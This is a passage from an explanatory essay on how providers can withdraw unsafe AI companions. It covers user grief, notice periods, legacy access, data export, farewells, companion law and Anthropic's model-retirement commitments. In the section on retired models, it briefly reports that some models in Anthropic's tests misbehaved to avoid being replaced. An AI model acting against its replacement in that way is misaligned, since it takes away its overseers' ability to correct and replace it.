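People's beliefs about a withdrawal may affect them as much as the length of the notice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues, at the MIT Media Lab, searched 307,717 posts from five Reddit communities for accounts of companions that had ended or changed. They used a language model to pick out 86,551 candidates and analysed about 800 posts by hand, stopping when two further rounds of reading found nothing new.

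The size of the archive is weak evidence of how common such losses are. The researchers refer to more than 80,000 posts about endings, but when they read a random sample of 500 posts themselves, only 10% were about endings. At that rate, the whole archive would contain about 31,000. Also, more than four-fifths of the posts came from the Character.AI community.

The analysis identified three beliefs that went with different reactions:

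- **Cause.** People who blamed the company often thought their companion was still intact, "trapped behind the Safety Layer", as one wrote, and looked for ways to free it. Those who thought the companion itself had changed were more inclined to look back on the relationship.
- **Finality.** People who thought the change was reversible were the ones who tended to keep trying to repair it, in what the researchers call fixing cycles.
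- **Humanlikeness.** People who gave the companion a human name and wrote about it as a partner or relative tended to describe heartbreak. Those who treated it more like a tool mostly complained about the service.

These associations come from what people chose to post. Grief could be a cause of the belief in reversibility as well as a result of it, since somebody who can't bear to lose a companion may persuade themselves that it can be saved. The researchers also judged people's beliefs and feelings from the same posts.

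Still, the findings suggest that safety updates pose a particular problem. The app still opens and the companion still answers, so users have a reason to hope that the old version exists somewhere within it. A provider that has decided on a permanent change should tell users so plainly, but it should not call a change permanent while it is still considering a reversal.

People who ended the relationship themselves seemed to reach closure more easily. One had agreed on rules with a different AI assistant, including no "one last message" and no search for a replacement character. These users may have coped better because they were ready to leave, so a provider can't assume that asking others to do the same would work as well. It could at least let people choose their own last day before the final deadline.

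### Four design principles

Poonsiriwong and colleagues combined their findings with theories of grief and motivation to produce four principles for ending a companion relationship, and drew mock-up screens to illustrate each. The mock-ups show the companion as a cloud because people already know that clouds form and disappear.

| Principle | Problem it addresses | What the mock-ups show |
|---|---|---|
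| Closure, not ambiguous loss | Users can't tell whether the companion has gone | The companion proposes an ending and explains that the user will keep the skills they practised |
| Restoration, not rumination | Users keep trying to repair the companion | The app reviews what the user has gained and suggests something new |
| Practice, not artificial intimacy | Users become attached to role-play characters | A labelled role-play mode has a visible exit button, and a discussion follows |
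| Relatedness, not dependency | Users replace one companion with another | The app encourages the user to write to a friend and provides a box for the message |

Nobody has tested these designs on users, as the researchers acknowledge. They would also work better for a new companion designed to be temporary than for one that people have treated as a spouse for two years. The last two principles are mainly ways to prevent strong attachment. In the first set of mock-ups, the app suggests an ending once the user has made social progress, but a provider withdrawing a dangerous product can't wait for that.

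The fourth principle depends on the person having somebody to write to. For some people in the study, a companion had been the only safe place to talk about their gender, sexuality or mental health. Suggesting that they contact an old friend could be useless or even painful. The researchers recognise this, and say the aim should be to build people's capacity for human relationships without taking away what may be their only support.

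### Gradual reduction

A provider can reduce access in stages, as Character.AI did when it limited teenagers to two hours a day before ending their open-ended chats. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest running the old and new models side by side for a while, or adding a "sunset mode" in which the companion acknowledges the coming change. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* describes a hypothetical companion that gradually becomes more independent or wants longer periods of rest.

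No study has compared gradual and abrupt withdrawal of a companion. The way a provider reduces use may matter, because users in the Replika experiments expected to mourn a companion that had turned cold and rejected them. A companion that seems less interested each week might have the same effect. A provider that wants to taper use would probably do better to shorten the conversations without changing the companion's manner.

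A daily limit has one safety advantage over simple notice, because it restricts the heaviest users first, and they may be the most exposed to harm. But it could also cut somebody off during a crisis, so the provider would need to keep a way of reaching help available after the limit was reached.

### Legacy access

The best-known example of legacy access is OpenAI keeping GPT-4o available to paying users for about six months. In the Replika experiments, people expected to mourn less if they had the option to go back, but they still expected to mourn.

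De Freitas and colleagues had expected legacy access to comfort people who already felt they had lost their companion. The results fitted a different explanation, that people who could return to the original were less likely to feel it had gone. If this is how legacy access helps, withdrawing it later may only postpone the loss. The researchers did not test temporary access. The record number of protest posts around GPT-4o's final retirement suggests that six months of legacy access was not enough for everyone.

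Legacy access also leaves the danger in place. That may be acceptable if the risk is small and the provider can limit access to existing adult users until a fixed date. The provider could also add stronger filters, but these might make the old version feel different. If a companion encourages people to harm themselves, the provider should not offer legacy access.

### Data export and migration

An export can give people a record to read or the materials to rebuild the companion. Inflection, which made the assistant Pi, provided a tool for exporting conversations when it shifted its focus to business customers. After ByteDance closed Doubao's agents, people could still read their old chats for three months. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend open, readable export formats so people can keep a meaningful record of the relationship.

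In their own study, however, saved conversations helped sustain the fixing cycle, because the user who described being unable to stop had been feeding them back into the system. Do and colleagues found that transition support was associated with less loneliness, but that support included refunds and other measures as well as export, so the finding can't show whether export helped.

How much a provider should hand over to users depends on what made the companion unsafe. If the old model was to blame, the provider could help users move to a service it has checked. If the danger would move with the companion, the provider might give users a readable record but no file that another service can load. This would only slow a determined user, who could extract a character description from the record.

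*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* proposes insurance to keep a failed company's servers running or a contractual duty to release its code. Either could help people who would otherwise lose a harmless companion when the company goes bankrupt. But, as with OpenMoxie, any such duty would need an exception for unsafe companions.

### A farewell

Saying goodbye can be awkward even when it isn't permanent. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas describes farewells as "emotionally sensitive events" and says people may say goodbye ten times before they leave. A farewell from the companion itself is therefore risky, because a company that earns money from engagement has a reason to take advantage of that hesitation.

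No study has measured whether Jibo's closing message made its owners feel better or worse. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* offers a suggestive example from the Tamagotchi, a pocket-sized electronic pet popular in the 1990s. Tamagotchis died when neglected, which distressed some children. Others grew up, found a partner and left. A happy departure may be gentler for a child than a death, though parents would have to decide whether to go along with the story.

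With adults, this kind of story is harder to justify. In the posts that Poonsiriwong and colleagues read, people rarely tried to reverse a change that they attributed to the companion's own choice. A provider could therefore reduce attempts to get around the withdrawal by having the companion announce that it wants to leave, much as the cloud does in their mock-ups. But this would be deceptive when the company has made the decision, and some users would feel that a partner had rejected them. Telling users that the company withdrew the companion for safety may lead more of them to attempt a rescue, but it is still better to tell the truth and make a rescue unnecessary by giving them a proper goodbye.

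The provider should also write and check the farewell in advance. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* notes that Sewell Setzer killed himself shortly after the Character.AI chatbot asked him to "come home". This is a good reason not to let a model improvise a goodbye to somebody who may be suicidal, even though it doesn't establish that the message caused his death. A fixed message should contain no plea and no promise of a reunion. It adds little danger, whereas an unrestricted last conversation could repeat the behaviour that led to the withdrawal.

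### Human support

Counselling contacts, like those Character.AI gave its teenage users, are the easiest kind of human support to provide, but a distressed person has to make the first call.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues want companies to involve specialists in grief and mental health while planning a change, rather than afterwards. They also propose an impact assessment before each update or safety measure, covering how users are likely to interpret it. One user who had managed to quit said the most important thing was "I did not stay alone in my own head with it." This is a plausible argument for human contact, but it comes from one person who had already chosen to leave.

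No study has compared people who got such support during a withdrawal with people who didn't. Support has the advantage of not requiring anyone to keep using the companion. The main risk is to privacy, since a provider that wants to contact its most vulnerable users may have to search conversations to find them. The provider could reduce this intrusion by offering every user a person to talk to. It should make the offer before the closure, while people are still opening the app.

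### Anthropic's retired models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made unusually detailed promises about retired models. On 4 November 2025, it committed to preserving the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of any it used significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to record any preferences the model expressed about future models, though it did not promise to act on those preferences.

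The company retires models because, in a passage quoted by Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, the cost and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in line with their number. It gives four reasons for softening the process:

- Some users value a particular model and lose it.
- Researchers can no longer study or compare it.
- Retirement may create safety risks. In Anthropic's tests, some models that faced replacement had misbehaved in an effort to avoid it.
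- The models might have welfare that matters morally, which Anthropic considers uncertain.

Anthropic first tried the interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6. According to the announcement excerpted in *Anthropic Model Depreciation Process* (Kellogg, 2025), the model was generally neutral about its retirement and asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who had come to value particular models. Anthropic then standardised the interview and published a trial support page for people changing models. The request is not evidence of what those users need, since the model could have picked up the idea from its training text, but there are good independent reasons for such a page.

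Claude Opus 3, which was retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that Anthropic made an exception by keeping the model available to all paying users, and gave it a newsletter for weekly essays. The company cited user demand, safety and uncertainty about the model's moral status. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic says it hopes to make other past models public again at some point.

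In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz praised the original commitments as going beyond anything at other AI laboratories, but wanted practical ways for people to keep using older models. For an attached user this is the important gap, because storing a model's weights doesn't let the user talk to it.

When a model is unsafe, private storage is a reasonable compromise. Researchers can still examine the fault, and the company can reverse a mistaken withdrawal. The danger to the public is small as long as nobody steals the weights. But people who know the model still exists may find it harder to accept that the companion has gone. A promise of private storage also lasts only as long as the company does. If Anthropic failed, a buyer might acquire the weights of an unsafe model, much as another company acquired the rights to Moxie.

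### How long a notice should last

Whether notice does more good than harm depends on how dangerous the companion is. In an invented example, 100,000 people use a companion, and continued use seriously harms one of them each week. Closing it abruptly would seriously harm ten people, while closing it after proper preparation would seriously harm five.

Preparation therefore prevents five harms, and each week of delay adds one. In general, if $r$ people come to harm per week of continued use, $A$ from an abrupt closure and $P$ from a prepared one, a notice of $N$ weeks is worthwhile when

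$$rN + P < A, \quad \text{or} \quad N < \frac{A-P}{r}.$$

Here the limit is $(10-5)/1 = 5$ weeks. At exactly five weeks, ten people come to harm with or without the notice.

Five weeks is the break-even point, so the best length is shorter. Much of the benefit of notice may come early, when people learn what is happening, save their conversations and tell someone. The next table, also invented, assumes that the benefit builds up over three weeks:

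| Weeks of notice | Harmed by continued use | Harmed by the closure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Two weeks is the best of these options. A third week would help people prepare a little more, but another week of use would do more harm than the extra preparation would prevent.

If the danger is acute, the provider should close the service immediately and put its effort into helping people afterwards. If the companion harms ten people a week instead of one, the limit on notice falls to half a week, which is probably too short for much of the preparation to work. Two weeks of notice would harm at least 25 people, compared with ten from an immediate closure.

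The danger may also be confined to a few users. Suppose the original harm of one person a week falls entirely on 1,000 users the provider can identify, and that this group would also suffer half the harm from any closure. Cutting them off at once would harm five people. The other 99,000 could have as much notice as they needed, and closure would harm 2.5 of them, for a total of 7.5. Giving everyone the same notice would harm five people plus one for each week of notice, so treating the groups separately does less harm whenever full preparation takes longer than two and a half weeks. But this approach depends on finding the right 1,000 people, and an abrupt cutoff is harsh on those who already have the most to lose. They should get human support immediately.

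A longer notice period can look better when users would move to other services, because the withdrawal then prevents less harm. If half of the danger would follow them, each week of delay adds only half as much harm, and the original limit rises to ten weeks.

No provider has published real values for any of these quantities. Counting people treats all serious harms as equal, which would be wrong if continued use caused deaths while an abrupt closure mainly caused weeks of sadness. A provider should make its estimates before it sees the protests, which will come mostly from people the closure would hurt.

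### What the law requires at the end of a service

American companion laws mostly regulate a service while it is running. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion providers to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to remind users periodically that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a crisis procedure and adds protections for children, including reminders to take a break and measures against sexually explicit content.

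Neither law requires companies to give a notice period before closing a companion, offer a farewell, let users move the companion elsewhere or provide counselling afterwards. The crisis procedures would still apply during a notice period, when users may be particularly distressed, but they offer little once there are no conversations to respond to. Privacy law can fill one gap, as in California, where people can ask larger companies for a copy of their personal data.

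Poonsiriwong and colleagues call California's rules a promising first step and want legislators to extend them to cover how companions are discontinued. China's Interim Measures already go a little further by requiring advance notice where possible.

Under the European Union's 2019 directive on digital content and services, a company that makes a service noticeably worse must tell consumers reasonably far in advance, and they can generally cancel without charge within 30 days. They lose that right if the company lets them keep the unmodified version at no extra cost. This exception is sensible for most software, but it gives companies that offer companions a small incentive to leave the older, more dangerous version available.

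A minimum notice period for companions would prevent some of the worst commercial closures. Judging by the invented figures above, legislators should include an exception for acute, documented danger.

### A sequence for a provider

A provider that has decided to withdraw an unsafe companion could proceed in this order:

| Step | What the provider does | Evidence or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stops new sign-ups and immediately cuts off anyone in acute danger, with human help available | Judgement |
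| 2 | Finds the faulty part and changes as little else as possible | Some evidence: people in experiments by De Freitas and colleagues expected to mourn a changed personality, though the change was imaginary |
| 3 | Removes pleas and attempts to make users feel guilty | Evidence from experiments, all with brief encounters |
| 4 | Announces the reason, the date and whether the decision is final | Weak evidence: the experiment by Kim and colleagues for a warning, and Reddit posts for finality |
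| 5 | Reduces daily use without making the companion colder | Judgement on the limit; imagined scenarios support avoiding coldness |
| 6 | Gives users a readable copy of their conversations | Judgement; the statistical evidence covers transition support as a whole |
| 7 | Offers a fixed farewell and contact with trained people | Judgement |
| 8 | Closes on the announced date and stores the model privately | Judgement |
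| 9 | Checks how many people stopped, moved elsewhere or needed help, and publishes the totals | Judgement |

If the danger is acute for all users, the provider should close the service first. It can still send them an explanation, a copy of their conversations and an offer of help the same day.
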